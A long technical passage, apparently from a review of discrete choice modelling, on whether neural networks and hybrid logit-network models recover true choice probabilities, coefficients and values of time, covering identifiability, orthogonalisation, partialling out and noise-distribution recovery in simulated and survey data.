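Wang and colleagues would regard the coefficient errors as largely beside the point. They argue that an analyst should try to recover the function that gives the choice probabilities, because market shares, elasticities and values of time all follow from it. They define two losses for choices between two options. Prediction loss is the share of choices that the model predicts wrongly. Interpretation loss is the average squared gap between the true probability of one option, $s^*(x)$, and the model's estimate of it, $s(x)$:

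$$L_{0/1} = \mathrm{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y \neq f(x)\}\big] \qquad\qquad L_e = \mathrm{E}\big[(s^*(x) - s(x))^2\big]$$

Here $x$ is the attributes and traits, $y$ is 1 if the person takes the option and 0 otherwise, and $f(x)$ is the predicted choice. For the commuters who take the train with probability 0.70, the model that estimates 0.55 has the same prediction loss as the true probability, 0.30, but its interpretation loss is 0.0225, compared with zero for the true probability.

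A lemma in their appendix makes the argument considerably stronger:

$$\mathrm{E}\big[(y - s(x))^2\big] = \mathrm{E}\big[(y - s^*(x))^2\big] + \mathrm{E}\big[(s^*(x) - s(x))^2\big]$$

Expanding the square on the left also produces a cross term, which is zero because $y$ equals $s^*(x)$ on average among people with the same $x$. An analyst can measure the left side on new choices. The first term on the right is the unavoidable randomness of the choices, which is the same for every model, and the second is the interpretation loss. In the train example, the left side is 0.2325, the randomness is 0.21 and the interpretation loss is 0.0225.

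Given enough new choices, the model with the lower squared prediction error also has the lower interpretation loss, so an analyst can tell which of two models is closer to the truth without knowing the truth. This link between prediction and recovery holds for squared error but not for accuracy, and the comparison is an average over the kinds of people and options in the data. It also doesn't show how close either model is to the truth, because nobody can separately observe the unavoidable part of the prediction error in survey data.

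Wang and colleagues tested the idea on simulated choices with 20 or 50 input variables and sample sizes from 100 to one million. They compared a logit model that was linear in the inputs to a network with five layers of 100 units each.

In the first scenario, the true utility was linear, with every coefficient equal to 1 or −1. The logit model did slightly better than the network on both losses, but the network came close despite having about 2,000 times as many parameters. Both models needed about 10,000 choices to approach the lowest possible losses.

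In the second case, the true utility also contained the square of every variable. The logit model stopped improving after about 1,000 choices because no straight line could fit the true curve. The network had lower losses than the logit model even in fairly small samples, long before it had enough choices to reproduce that curve.

The third scenario added products of variables and withheld some of the inputs. The network again did better on both measures, although neither model could reach the lowest possible loss.

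The team also compared the two models on up to 500,000 trips from a national travel survey in the United States, where they could measure only prediction loss. The logit model predicted better with about 1,000 trips, and the network did with more than 10,000. Wang and colleagues conclude that a network predicts better and is more interpretable than a logit model unless the analyst knows the choice task completely and has fewer than 10,000 choices.

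In the simulations, the model that predicted better also had the lower interpretation loss, much as the lemma would suggest. But the logit model was always linear, and an analyst who thought of adding squared terms would have had a much stronger model in the second scenario. More importantly, the comparison does not assess slopes or values of time, and errors in utility hardly affect the interpretation loss when one option is almost certain, which is common here. In the first scenario with 20 inputs, if the inputs are independent and have a variance of one, about half of the simulated people have a choice probability above 0.95 or below 0.05.

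### Accurate models with implausible slopes

An audit of two very accurate models shows that their slopes can be badly wrong on real data. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice*, examined networks trained in advance on large collections of data tables to make predictions for a new table with little further work. The researchers raised the cost of one travel option by 1 percent of its observed range and checked whether the predicted probability of that option fell. They used similar small changes in time and cost to compute values of time.

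Swissmetro is a Swiss survey with 10,719 hypothetical choices among car, train and a proposed high-speed line. A network called Mitra predicted 77.7 percent of its test choices correctly, against 63.7 percent for a logit model, but Mitra's median value of time was 0.30 francs an hour, compared with 79.7 for the logit model. On a sample of 10,000 trips in London, Mitra was again more accurate, at 74.2 percent against 69.8, but a higher cost reduced the predicted choice probability in only 50.8 percent of cases. Mitra's value of time was negative for 40 percent of the public transport observations and 65 percent of the driving observations.

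Wang, Sun and colleagues suggest that the network fails to separate the characteristics of people who choose an option from their reasons for choosing it. If wealthy travellers make expensive trips and strongly prefer certain modes, the network uses a high cost to help predict that a traveller will choose the option. This works well for predicting similar trips but is useless for setting fares.

Nobody knows the true values of time in these data, so the logit model is an imperfect benchmark. Its estimate of 79.7 francs is close to a published estimate of 71.1, but that estimate comes from the same survey. In London it gives 1.76 pounds an hour for public transport, well below the 5 to 20 pounds that the audit lists as the published range for commuters. The tiny changes in cost may also pick up small fluctuations in Mitra's predictions that would matter less for a large fare rise. Even so,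 a value of a third of a franc an hour is implausible for Swiss travellers.

Wang, Sun and colleagues propose a repair that first fits the logit model, then freezes its coefficients and trains a correction that uses Mitra's predictions. Accuracy on Swissmetro rises from 63.7 to 76.6 percent, but the value of time stays at 79.7 francs because the second stage cannot change it. The gain in accuracy is therefore no evidence that 79.7 francs is correct. Yun and colleagues found that a logit model, a plain network and their own hybrid differed less in accuracy than in what an analyst could learn from them about how people choose.

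### When nearly equal probabilities hide different utilities

Theorists have asked a more general form of the question, which is whether two models with nearly the same predictions must be similar inside. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models of the form

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x) \cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x) \cdot g(y'))}$$

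where $f(x)$ is a list of numbers that a network computes from the input, such as an image, and $g(y)$ is a list of the same length for each possible label. This is the logit formula with $f(x) \cdot g(y)$ as the utility of label $y$. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their lists vary in enough directions, then an invertible linear transformation turns one model's $f$ into the other's. Exact agreement thus determines the internal representation up to a change of coordinates.

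Even nearly exact agreement between two models' predictions does not establish recovery, because their representations can still differ. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models that give the same label the same highest probability for every input but arrange the remaining labels differently. As they increased the length of $g$ from 3 to 18, which made the most probable label more certain, the KL divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation between the models' representations, after the best linear matching, stayed at or below 0.001.

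Two models of travel choice can make almost identical predictions until an option is removed. Suppose one model gives car, train and bicycle utilities of 0, −8 and −12 for some commuter, and another gives them 0, −12 and −8. Both predict the car almost with certainty, and the KL divergence between their predictions is 0.0013. But if the city closes the road to cars, the first model gives the train a probability of 98 percent, and the second gives the bicycle 98 percent. Doubling all the utilities would reduce the divergence with the car available to less than one millionth. Most travel data contain many closer choices, so the problem is rarely this extreme for a whole sample. It matters most for people who currently have only one realistic option, and they are often the people a new service is meant to help.

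Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between models based on how differences in log-probability vary across inputs and labels, and prove that a small distance guarantees similar representations. In a logit model these differences are utility differences, so the models have to agree about unlikely options as well as likely ones. This is difficult to check with choice data because few people choose the unlikely options. The guarantee is also loose, and the image classifiers the team trained were too far apart for it to apply.

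Those classifiers also show that two models can have nearly the same average score and still disagree about individual cases. Two training runs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their predictions differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, and the correlation between their representations was only 0.55. On simulated data, wider networks had more similar predictions and more similar representations.

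### Twenty models and 4.5 million judgements

A model-recovery test checks whether comparing predictive accuracy is at least enough to identify the right model from a list. The experimenter generates choices from one candidate model, fits every candidate to them, and checks whether the one that generated the choices predicts best. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) ran a very large test of this kind with models of how people perceive images.

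Their data come from a task in which people saw three photographs of objects and picked the odd one out. The candidates were 20 neural networks trained for computer vision. Each network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, its features, and Avitan and Golan allowed a linear transformation of those features to fit the human choices. If $S_{bc}$ is the similarity of photographs $b$ and $c$ after the transformation, the probability that a person picks $a$ is

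$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(S_{bc}/T)}{\exp(S_{ab}/T) + \exp(S_{ac}/T) + \exp(S_{bc}/T)}$$

This is a multinomial logit in which the utility of choosing $a$ as the odd one out is the similarity of the other two items, and $T$ controls how noisy the choices are.

Avitan and Golan fitted all 20 models to 4.5 million human judgements. Several came close to the best accuracy that human inconsistency allows, and no model was significantly better than the rest. They then adjusted $T$ in each model so that its simulated answers were as variable as people's. In the human data, a participant's answer matched the other participants' most common answer 67.8 percent of the time.

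Next they used each fitted model to generate synthetic answers to new sets of three photographs, and fitted all 20 models to those answers from scratch. The winner was the model with the highest accuracy on photographs held out of training. They repeated this with 30 random sets of photographs for each generating model, for a total of 600 simulations at each of 18 sample sizes.

The procedure found the generating model less than 20 percent of the time with a few thousand training judgements, less than 50 percent with 100,000, and less than 80 percent even with 4.2 million. Guessing would find it 5 percent of the time.

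The mistakes were systematic. A version of OpenAI's CLIP repeatedly ranked first on data that other networks had generated, and four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on their own data. Giving every model the same number of features, and therefore the same number of adjustable weights, did not help. Identifying the general type of model was not much easier. In an enlarged set of 30 networks, the top-ranked network had the same type of training objective as the generating network 73.7 percent of the time, and the same type of architecture 70.3 percent of the time.

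Avitan and Golan looked for the causes with a regression that predicted the generating model's lead in accuracy over each rival. The lead was smaller when fitting the human data had greatly changed the generating model's pattern of similarities between photographs, and larger when it had greatly changed the rival's pattern. The lead was also smaller when the generating model's transformed features varied in many independent directions.

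The model that generated the answers can lose to a wrong one, plausibly because it has more to relearn. With 1,000 features, the transformation has a million weights. If the generating model needed a large transformation to match people, it must estimate that transformation again from noisy answers. A rival whose original features already resemble human judgements starts closer to the target, so it is easier to fit.

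Avitan and Golan repeated the test with four fitting methods of increasing flexibility: the original features, one weight per feature, a transformation down to ten dimensions, and the full transformation. More flexible methods predicted the human data more accurately but were worse at identifying the generating model. An analyst who chose the method with the best predictions would therefore choose the one worst at identifying that model.

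These simulations choose the winning model by accuracy, which ignores how confident each prediction was. Ranking the models by likelihood would use more of the information in the answers and might recover the generating model more often. The percentages also depend on which networks are in the set. But the test is easier than real research in one important way, because the true model is always among the candidates, so Avitan and Golan describe success in such a test as necessary but not sufficient.

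Recovery can work well when the candidates are more structured. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people learn what others value, used likelihood to compare utility functions that differed in which components they included. It simulated 73 agents, the same number as its human participants, with realistic parameters and noise, and recovered the utility function that had generated their choices. Each candidate had far fewer parameters to fit than a network with a million-weight transformation.

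Avitan and Golan suggest restricting the transformation, building better assumptions into the models, and choosing photographs on which the models disagree. The last suggestion applies directly to travel surveys. When the extra time is between 20 and 40 minutes, distinguishing the straight line from the logarithmic curve takes about 140,000 choices. At five extra minutes, the two predict probabilities of 0.44 and 0.74, so about 40 choices would be enough.

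## When the formula and the network use the same variables

Whenever a variable enters both the formula and the network, two versions of a hybrid model can have the same utility function and differ only in how they divide it between the two parts. An analyst can't tell these versions apart by asking about the right journeys, which helps only when the utility functions differ.

Let $x$ be travel time, with a coefficient $\beta$ in the formula, and let the network compute some function $r(x)$. For any number $d$,

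$$\beta x + r(x) = (\beta + d)\,x + \big(r(x) - d\,x\big)$$

A flexible network can represent $r(x) - dx$ about as well as $r(x)$, so adding any $d$ to the formula's coefficient and subtracting $dx$ from the network gives a model with the same utilities, choice probabilities and likelihood. In the earlier example, a coefficient of −0.030 in the formula and another −0.015 in the network add up to the true −0.045. With $d = -0.015$, the whole effect moves into the formula. With $d = 0.030$, it moves into the network, and an analyst who reads the formula will report that commuters place no value on time. Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2020), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, make this argument for regression models in general and note that the problem does not matter for prediction. More data does not determine $d$, which depends on arbitrary details of training, such as the starting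 weights.

The total slope, $\beta + r'(x)$, is the same for every $d$, so the analyst could report it instead. But it varies with travel time, it has no ready-made standard error, and a network's slopes can be inaccurate even where its probabilities are accurate.

### Separate inputs

Sifringer and colleagues designed L-MNL to avoid the problem. Their rule is that the network's output must not depend on any variable $t$ whose coefficient the analyst wants to read:

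$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial t} = 0$$

The formula's slope is then the whole slope. The rule applies only to the response to $t$, so the formula may still divide cost by income while the network takes income as an input. This is allowed because, at a given income, only the formula responds to cost.

They tested L-MNL on simulated choices between two options with the utility

$$V = -p + 0.5\,a + 0.5\,b + q\,c$$

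where $p$ has the role of a price. The imagined analyst knows that $p$, $a$ and $b$ matter but not that $q$ and $c$ matter through their product. L-MNL has the first three variables in its formula and the other two in a network with 25 hidden units. The overlapping hybrid has all five in both parts, and the plain logit has all five in a linear formula. The team simulated 100 data sets, each with 1,000 choices for fitting and 200 for testing. The table gives averages over the data sets, and the last column is the error in the ratio of the coefficients on $p$ and $a$.

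| Model | Accuracy, test | NLL, test | Error, coefficient on $p$ | Error, coefficient on $a$ | Error, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly specified logit | 77% | 0.47 | 6.4% | 14.4% | 10.8% |
| L-MNL | 76% | 0.49 | 7.1% | 15.2% | 11.3% |
| Overlapping hybrid | 75% | 0.54 | 60% | 74% | 460% |
| Network alone | 74% | 0.56 | – | – | – |
| Plain logit | 66% | 0.62 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 15.5% |

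L-MNL comes very close to the model with the true formula. The gap of 0.7 percentage points on the price coefficient is about the size of the Monte Carlo error with 100 data sets. L-MNL's standard errors are also usable. A standard test did not reject the true coefficient in 95 percent of cases, compared with 97.5 percent for the correctly specified logit and 25.5 percent for the overlapping hybrid.

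The overlapping hybrid predicts almost as well as L-MNL and nine percentage points better than the plain logit, but its coefficient errors are more than twice as large as the plain logit's. The 460 percent average error in the ratio needs careful interpretation, because a ratio becomes very large when its denominator is near zero. If the estimated coefficients are 40 percent of the true value for $p$ and 26 percent for $a$, their ratio is 54 percent too high. If the estimate for $a$ is instead 7 percent of the true value, the ratio is 470 percent too high. The average shows that the ratio is useless, but it is a poor guide to the typical error.

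Overlap may not explain all of the damage. The overlapping hybrid's network also has more inputs than L-MNL's. It overfits more, with 83 percent accuracy on the training choices. Sifringer and colleagues evaluated only the coefficients in the formula, so the experiment does not show how accurate the hybrid's total slopes were.

### Why the plain logit kept the ratio

The plain logit omits the term that matters most. With the distributions in the paper, the difference in $qc$ between the two options has a variance of about 2.4, compared with 1.7 for everything else in the systematic utility. The logit can only treat $qc$ as noise. The true noise has a variance of 3.3, so the logit faces a total of about 5.7. Since it fixes the noise scale at one, its coefficients must shrink, roughly by a factor of

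$$\sqrt{\frac{3.3}{3.3 + 2.4}} = 0.76$$

This predicts estimates about 24 percent too small, close to the reported error of 26.7 percent on both coefficients. Both shrink by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio, the value of time. A planner who needed only that ratio would have done far better with the plain logit than with the overlapping hybrid, despite its 66 percent accuracy.

The cancellation depends on the design, in which the omitted term is unrelated to $p$ and $a$ and so adds noise without changing one coefficient relative to the other. If the term rose with the price, the price coefficient would include part of its effect, and the ratio would be wrong too.

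Similar shrinkage may occur in survey data. Hetzenecker and Osterhaus found that the average coefficients on cost, service frequency and travel time were smallest in a plain logit and grew with a model's likelihood on new choices. One would expect this if the better models leave less of the utility in the noise.

L-MNL has the same weakness when a variable that matters is missing from both its formula and its network. Sifringer and colleagues added a term $u$ to the true utility and withheld it from every model. By the same calculation, this omission should shrink L-MNL's coefficients by about 9 percent. L-MNL's average error rose from 7.1 to 11.2 percent for $p$ and from 15.2 to 21.1 percent for $a$. The plain logit's errors rose to 34.2 percent for $p$ and 38.7 percent for $a$.

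### Network size and the order of fitting

The team also varied the network from no hidden units to 5,000. With fewer than about ten units, the network did not capture the interaction, and L-MNL kept some of the plain logit's bias. With 10 to 100 units, the coefficients were stable, and they varied between data sets about as much as the true model's. Larger networks overfitted, and the coefficients began to drift. The fit to the test choices also worsened, so in this case an analyst who didn't know the true coefficients could have noticed the problem.

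An analyst might prefer to fit the formula and the network one after the other, especially when the formula has three coefficients and the network has thousands of weights. Sifringer and colleagues compared the possible orders on data with true coefficients of −2 for $p$ and 1 for $a$.

| Order of fitting | Coefficient on $p$ | Coefficient on $a$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula first, then network | −1.41 | 0.75 | −1.88 |
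| Network first, then formula | −1.59 | 0.82 | −1.94 |
| Both together | −1.95 | 1.00 | −1.95 |

Fitting the formula first treats the interaction as noise, which shrinks the coefficients, and freezing them prevents later correction. Fitting the network first treats $p$, $a$ and $b$ as noise, which shrinks the learned interaction instead, so part of the interaction is still missing when the formula is fitted. Joint fitting also gave the best likelihood on the test choices. All three methods come close to the true ratio of −2, again because the omitted parts are unrelated to one another.

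### Correlated inputs

Separate inputs are not enough if one part can predict the other's variables. Let the formula contain $x$ and the network a different set of inputs $z$, and split $x$ into its average among people with the same $z$, written $m(z)$, and a remainder $v$. Then

$$\beta x + r(z) = \beta v + \big(\beta\, m(z) + r(z)\big)$$

The bracket contains only functions of $z$. Whatever value $\beta$ takes, a flexible $r$ can adjust to keep the bracket the same, so the data can inform $\beta$ only through $v$, the part of $x$ that the network's inputs cannot predict. For a logit model, the information formula from the one-coefficient example becomes

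$$I = \sum_n P_n(1 - P_n)\,\big(x_n - m(z_n)\big)^2$$

where $m(z)$ is now an average of $x$ in which each person has the weight $P(1-P)$.

If $x$ and $z$ follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, and the weights hardly vary, the standard error grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The factor is 1.09 at a correlation of 0.4, 1.67 at 0.8 and 3.2 at 0.95. In the extreme case, where $x$ is itself one of the network's inputs, $v$ and the information are both zero.

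Sifringer and colleagues tested this by replacing $q$ with a mixture of $p$ and $q$:

$$q' = s\,p + \sqrt{1 - s^2}\;q$$

Up to $s = 0.4$, L-MNL was practically as accurate as the true model, and up to 0.8 it had much smaller errors than plain logit models. The paper calls $s$ the correlation coefficient, but it would equal the correlation only if $p$ and $q$ had equal variances. By the paper's definitions, $q$ has more than five times the variance of $p$, so $s = 0.8$ corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5. The reassuring results therefore cover mild and moderate correlations.

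In another experiment, the true utility was $-2p + a + b + q$, and the price $p$ was the sum of $q$ and other random terms, so $p$ and $q$ had a correlation of about 0.58. In a logit that omits $q$, the ratio of the price coefficient to the coefficient on $a$ should be near −1.67, because $q$ rises by a third of a unit on average for each unit of $p$. L-MNL with $q$ in its network recovered the true ratio of −2, and Sifringer and colleagues concluded that such correlation does no harm. But the true logit also contains $q$, so both models can estimate the price coefficient only from the part of $p$ that $q$ does not predict. The correlation raises the standard errors of both by about 22 percent, so comparing the two models can't reveal the increase.

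A table of correlations is a weak check, because networks also use nonlinear relationships and combinations of inputs. If fares follow a zone map, a commuter's home zone and work zone may each correlate only weakly with the fare, yet a network given both can compute the fare exactly. A better check is to train a flexible model to predict $x$ from the network's inputs and measure how much of the variation in $x$ it fails to explain.

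### An indirect overlap

A variable can also reach the network through another model's predictions, as in the repair that Wang, Sun and colleagues proposed for networks such as Mitra. The small network that corrects the logit formula takes only Mitra's predicted probabilities as inputs, but Mitra used cost to make those predictions. *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions* proves that if cost is a continuous function of these probabilities and the small network is flexible enough, joint fitting leaves a ridge of cost coefficients with the same likelihood. The proof is the overlap argument with $x$ replaced by the function that recovers cost from the predictions.

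On the Swissmetro and London data, joint fitting reduced the cost coefficient by a factor of 2.8 to 4.3 on average, and by 1.8 to 10 in individual resamples of the training data. The value of time on Swissmetro fell from 91.6 francs an hour in the plain logit to between 66 and 74. Accuracy matched or slightly exceeded that of the version with frozen coefficients. In a survey about wearable devices, the cost coefficient roughly doubled, although cost was much easier to predict from the probabilities there. The increase is consistent with the theorem, which implies that the coefficient is arbitrary but not that it shrinks.

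Freezing the coefficients first, as the repair does, avoids the ridge but keeps all of the plain logit's omissions.

### What separation rules out

Under L-MNL's rule, the network does not take travel time as an input, so it cannot learn that high earners dislike travel time more than others do, or that the sixtieth minute is worse than the tenth. If such effects exist, the analyst must write them into the formula or accept a single coefficient that averages over them. TasteNet-MNL can learn the first effect, but it can learn the second only if the analyst adds a nonlinear time term to the formula.

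### Orthogonalising the learned part

An alternative is to let the network use every variable and then settle the division by convention. Rügamer, Kolb and Klein require the learned part to have no linear relationship with the variables in the formula. If the matrix $X$ holds those variables for all observations, including a column of ones, and $U$ holds the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, the model replaces $U$ with

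$$\tilde U = \big(I - X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\big)\,U$$

which is what remains of each column of $U$ after a linear regression on $X$. No multiple of $x$ is then left in the network to trade against $\beta$. The team simulated 20 data sets of 1,500 observations for each of several kinds of outcome, including binary ones with logit probabilities. Ten variables had linear effects, nonlinear effects and a joint interaction, and the network took all ten as inputs. The model recovered the nonlinear effects well except when the noise was extreme. *deepregression* (2021), which describes an R package for such models, has the software detect variables that appear in both parts and orthogonalise them automatically.

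The analyst can also do this after training. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, trains the hybrid without any constraint, regresses the network's contribution $\hat r$ on $X$, and moves the fitted linear part into the formula:

$$\tilde\beta = \hat\beta + (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \hat r$$

In the commuter example, the regression estimates the −0.015 in the network and adds it to the −0.030, without changing the predictions. In simulations with true coefficients between −2.5 and 2.5, the uncorrected hybrid usually had a root mean squared error above 1.5, so reporting zero for every coefficient would have been about as accurate. The correction removed most of that error.

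Orthogonalising during training causes problems that correcting the model after training avoids. Networks usually train on small batches of data, and if a batch has fewer observations than $X$ has columns, the projection removes the learned part entirely. A prediction for one commuter can also depend on who else is in the batch. On a benchmark data set about aerofoil noise, a model with projection during training had a mean squared prediction error of 113, only slightly better than the 119 for an additive model without a network. The version corrected after training had an error of 14.

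Both versions give a unique coefficient, but it may not be the one the analyst wants. Suppose the true disutility of a trip of $T$ minutes is $0.001\,T^2$, and trips are spread evenly between 20 and 60 minutes. The orthogonalised coefficient is the slope of the best straight line through that curve, −0.08 per minute. In a city where trips are spread evenly between 0 and 40 minutes, the same tastes give −0.04. With a cost coefficient of −0.004 per cent, the value of time is 12 dollars an hour in the first case and 6 in the second. Each value is a fair average for its own sample but does not apply to every trip.

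Orthogonalisation causes a more serious problem when the network contains a separate variable correlated with $x$. In the experiment with utility $-2p + a + b + q$, suppose a hybrid has learned the utility exactly, with −2 as the price coefficient in the formula and $q$ in the network. Regressing $q$ on the formula's variables gives a slope of one third on $p$, and orthogonalisation moves that part of $q$ into the formula. The price coefficient changes from −2 to −1.67, the same as if the analyst had never measured $q$. Orthogonalisation assigns all the shared linear variation to the formula, which is correct only when that variation is the effect of $x$.

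Logit models also pose a technical difficulty because the projection acts on utilities, and the probabilities are a nonlinear function of them. *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities* (2024) extends the method to such models to remove a protected variable's influence from predictions. In a logistic regression example, only the generalised version made the predictions uncorrelated with the protected variable.

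Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *findr*, use an orthogonalised network in a binary logit that predicts whether a borrower will default. They argue that identifiability is necessary but not sufficient for interpreting the coefficients, because the predictions may still depend mostly on the network. They therefore measure how much of the variation in log-odds comes from the formula, how often the formula alone leads to the same lending decision as the full model, and whether a variable's effect has the same direction in both. A choice modeller could use the same checks before reporting a value of time from the formula.

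### Penalising the learned part

A penalty on the size of the network's contribution can have the same effect as a projection. Richter and Kilbertus (2026), in *OrthoReg*, study the question for hybrid models of physical systems. Let $f$ be the function to learn, $h$ the formula and $g$ the network's contribution. The fit minimises

$$\|f - h - g\|^2 + \lambda\|g\|^2$$

For a given formula, the best network is $g = (f - h)/(1 + \lambda)$. Substituting it back leaves $\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\|f - h\|^2$, so for every positive $\lambda$ the best formula is the one that comes closest to $f$ without the network. The remainder is orthogonal to the formula's variables, as in Rügamer and colleagues' method. In the example with $q$, the price coefficient would again be −1.67 if the network could use all the variables.

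The equivalence fails if the analyst also penalises the formula's coefficients, for instance to select a few terms from a long list. Suppose the truth is the sum of two unrelated terms, each with a coefficient of 1. Both penalties have a strength of 0.1, and the one on the coefficients applies to their absolute values. Richter and Kilbertus's solution then gives coefficients of 0.45 in the formula, and the network supplies another 0.50 of each term. The formula's coefficients are therefore 55 percent too small, even though the total is only 5 percent too small. To fix this, Richter and Kilbertus penalise the overlap between the network and the formula, which they measure by squaring the average product of the network's output with each term in the formula. This improved the recovery of the formula on standard test systems.

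These results concern squared error and a penalty on the network's output. Common training software instead penalises the weights. Wang, Sun and colleagues point out that with a small penalty on the weights, the point reached on the ridge depends on the network's design and starting weights. Cross-validation can't find a better point because the validation likelihood is also flat along the ridge. A large penalty makes the solution unique but shrinks the coefficients and worsens the fit.

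### Partialling out

When $x$ is correlated with the network's inputs, the derivation above suggests a different approach, which is to estimate $\beta$ only from the variation those inputs cannot predict. The econometrician Peter Robinson proposed a method of this kind in 1988 for models of the form $y = \beta x + r(z) + e$. Averaging over people with the same $z$ and subtracting removes the unknown function:

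$$y - \mathrm{E}[y \mid z] = \beta\,\big(x - \mathrm{E}[x \mid z]\big) + e$$

The analyst estimates the two averages with any flexible method and regresses one set of residuals on the other. This procedure, partialling out, removes from $x$ whatever the network's inputs can predict. Orthogonalisation instead adjusts the network, removing whatever $x$ can predict. In the example with $q$, partialling out therefore gives −2 instead of −1.67.

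The subtraction doesn't work directly for choices, because $r(z)$ is inside the logit formula and does not cancel. The equivalent step is to choose the $\beta$ that solves

$$\sum_n (y_n - P_n)\,\big(x_n - m(z_n)\big) = 0$$

with the weighted average $m(z)$ from the information formula. If the learned function is wrong by a small amount $h(z)$, each probability changes by about $P(1-P)\,h(z)$. The average effect on the equation is then proportional to the average of $P(1-P)\,h(z)\,(x - m(z))$, which is zero for every $h$ because of how $m$ is defined. Small mistakes in the network therefore hardly affect $\beta$. Ordinary maximum likelihood has $x$ in place of $x - m(z)$, so it lacks this protection.

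Double machine learning combines such an equation with sample splitting, so that the network is never trained on the choices used to estimate $\beta$. Wang, Sun and colleagues call it the principled next step for their model, which already splits the sample but does not yet have the equation. The correction that Hetzenecker and Osterhaus tested works similarly for average coefficients, and their simulations show how much it can reduce precision.

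Partialling out estimates a single coefficient rather than a full hybrid model. If tastes vary, that coefficient is an average weighted toward people whose $x$ is hard to predict and who are nearly indifferent between their options. If the home and work zones determine the fare exactly, and the network uses both, then $x - m(z)$ is zero for everyone and any $\beta$ solves the equation. The analyst then has to drop one of the zones from the network, which risks bias, or run a survey that varies fares independently of where people live and work.

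## Recovering error terms, individual differences and hidden groups

In most of the recovery tests so far, the simulated people's noise had the extreme-value distribution that the logit formula assumes, and people with the same traits had the same tastes. Real commuters' noise may have a different distribution, two neighbours with equal incomes and similar jobs may feel very differently about the train, and travellers may fall into groups that no survey question records. An experimenter can build each of these features into simulated data and check whether a model recovers it.

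### Choosing the shape of the noise

*RUM-NN* (Bagheri, Ghasri and Barlow, 2025) replaces the logit formula with a simulation inside the network. For each person, the network computes the systematic utility of every option, adds a random draw to each, and records which option has the highest total. It repeats this $Q$ times with new draws, and an option's choice probability is the share of times it ranks first. The analyst chooses the distribution of the draws before training, and it can have any shape.

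A direct count of wins would not work for training, because a tiny change in a coefficient usually changes no winner and so gives the fitting procedure no direction to follow. RUM-NN therefore uses a very sharp softmax:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \frac{\exp(U_{qi}/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(U_{qj}/\lambda)}$$

Here $U_{qi}$ is the utility of option $i$ in draw $q$, noise included. With $\lambda$ at 0.0001, almost every term in the sum is very close to zero or one but still changes with the coefficients. The simulation also adds some error. For a commuter whose true probability of taking the train is 0.142, the standard error of the simulated probability is 0.11 with 10 draws and 0.011 with 1,000. In Bagheri and colleagues' tests, the average estimates were close to the true values with more than about 500 draws.

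The true utility function was linear in four variables, with coefficients of −1 for $p$, 0.5 for $a$, and 0.5 and 1 for the other two. The team simulated 100 data sets for each of three kinds of noise and compared RUM-NN with a logit and a probit, which assumes normal noise. The table gives the average estimates for the coefficients of $p$ and $a$.

| Noise in the data | Logit, $p$ and $a$ | Probit, $p$ and $a$ | RUM-NN, $p$ and $a$ |
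|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme value (Gumbel), two options | −1.00, 0.50 | −0.56, 0.28 | −1.00, 0.50 |
| Normal, two options | −1.62, 0.81 | −1.00, 0.50 | −1.00, 0.50 |
| Correlated normal, three options | −1.79, 0.89 | −1.00, 0.50 | −1.00, 0.50 |

RUM-NN recovers the coefficients in all three cases, with a spread between data sets similar to that of the correct statistical model. (The paper gives 1,000 choices per data set for the first experiment, but a spread as small as the reported 0.03 to 0.04 would take about 10,000, the number in the other two.)

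Bagheri and colleagues conclude that the logit could not recover the true parameters when the noise was normal. Yet every model in the table, right or wrong, gives the correct ratio of about −2 between the two coefficients. The wrong models misestimate only the scale of the coefficients, which cancels when a value of time is calculated as a ratio.

The third experiment used a correlation close to what a logit already assumes. It could have been a harder test, because correlated noise changes how people substitute between options in a way a logit cannot represent. The team set the third option's noise to zero and gave the noise of the other two a correlation of 0.4. Only differences between options affect choices, and if all three options had independent noise of equal variance, subtracting the third option's noise from the other two would leave a correlation of 0.5. If all three systematic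 utilities were equal, the third option would get 31.6 percent of choices with the planted correlation, compared with 33.3 percent under a logit. RUM-NN estimated the correlation at 0.38 on average, a small bias, but the experiment doesn't show how it would do with two nearly identical train lines.

In all three experiments, RUM-NN used the same linear form of utility function as the model that generated the data, and it was given the correct noise distribution. It had no hidden layers, so the experiments show that the method can estimate coefficients but do not test whether it can learn the form of the utility function. Bagheri and colleagues used the version with hidden layers only on real surveys. Pareto noise, which has a long right tail, gave the highest accuracy on Swissmetro, and exponential noise gave the highest on a London survey. Each improved on the usual extreme-value noise by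 less than one percentage point. As the example with Cauchy noise showed, such an improvement does not identify the true noise distribution.

### Stable differences between people

Surveys often ask each person to make several choices. A commuter who likes trains for reasons the formula leaves out will tend to choose the train every time, so the errors in that person's choices are correlated. The traditional remedy is a random-intercept model, which gives each person a constant for each option and assumes that these constants are normally distributed across the population. The analyst estimates their mean and standard deviation.

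*Functional effects models* replaces the random constants with a learned function of the person's traits:

$$V_{int} = g_i(s_n) + \sum_m \beta_{im}\, x_{imnt}$$

The function $g_i$ takes a person's traits $s_n$ and returns that person's constant for option $i$, and $x_{imnt}$ is attribute $m$ of option $i$ in the person's $t$-th choice. One version of the model learns $g_i$ with a neural network and has the structure of Sifringer and colleagues' L-MNL. Another uses gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

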